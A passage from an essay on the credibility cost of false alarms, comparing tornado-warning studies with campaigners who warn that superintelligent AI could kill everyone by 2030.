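Real audiences don't make this calculation and may punish both forecasters equally. In a 2009 study, the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States with more false warnings, apparently because residents had stopped taking cover. The effect could be weaker for a danger that nobody has seen, because people in those areas hear many warnings and soon learn whether each was right. It could also be stronger, because campaigners can't point to an earlier warning that proved correct.

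Campaigners reply that if they waited until they were certain, they would speak too late. They can also say that the book's title begins with "if", so a decade in which nobody builds a superintelligence would not refute it. Both points are fair, but they depend on listeners remembering a warning's conditions. Coxon wrote that people building AI believe it "could" kill everyone by the end of the decade, but if 2030 passes quietly, his opponents will quote the date without the "could".
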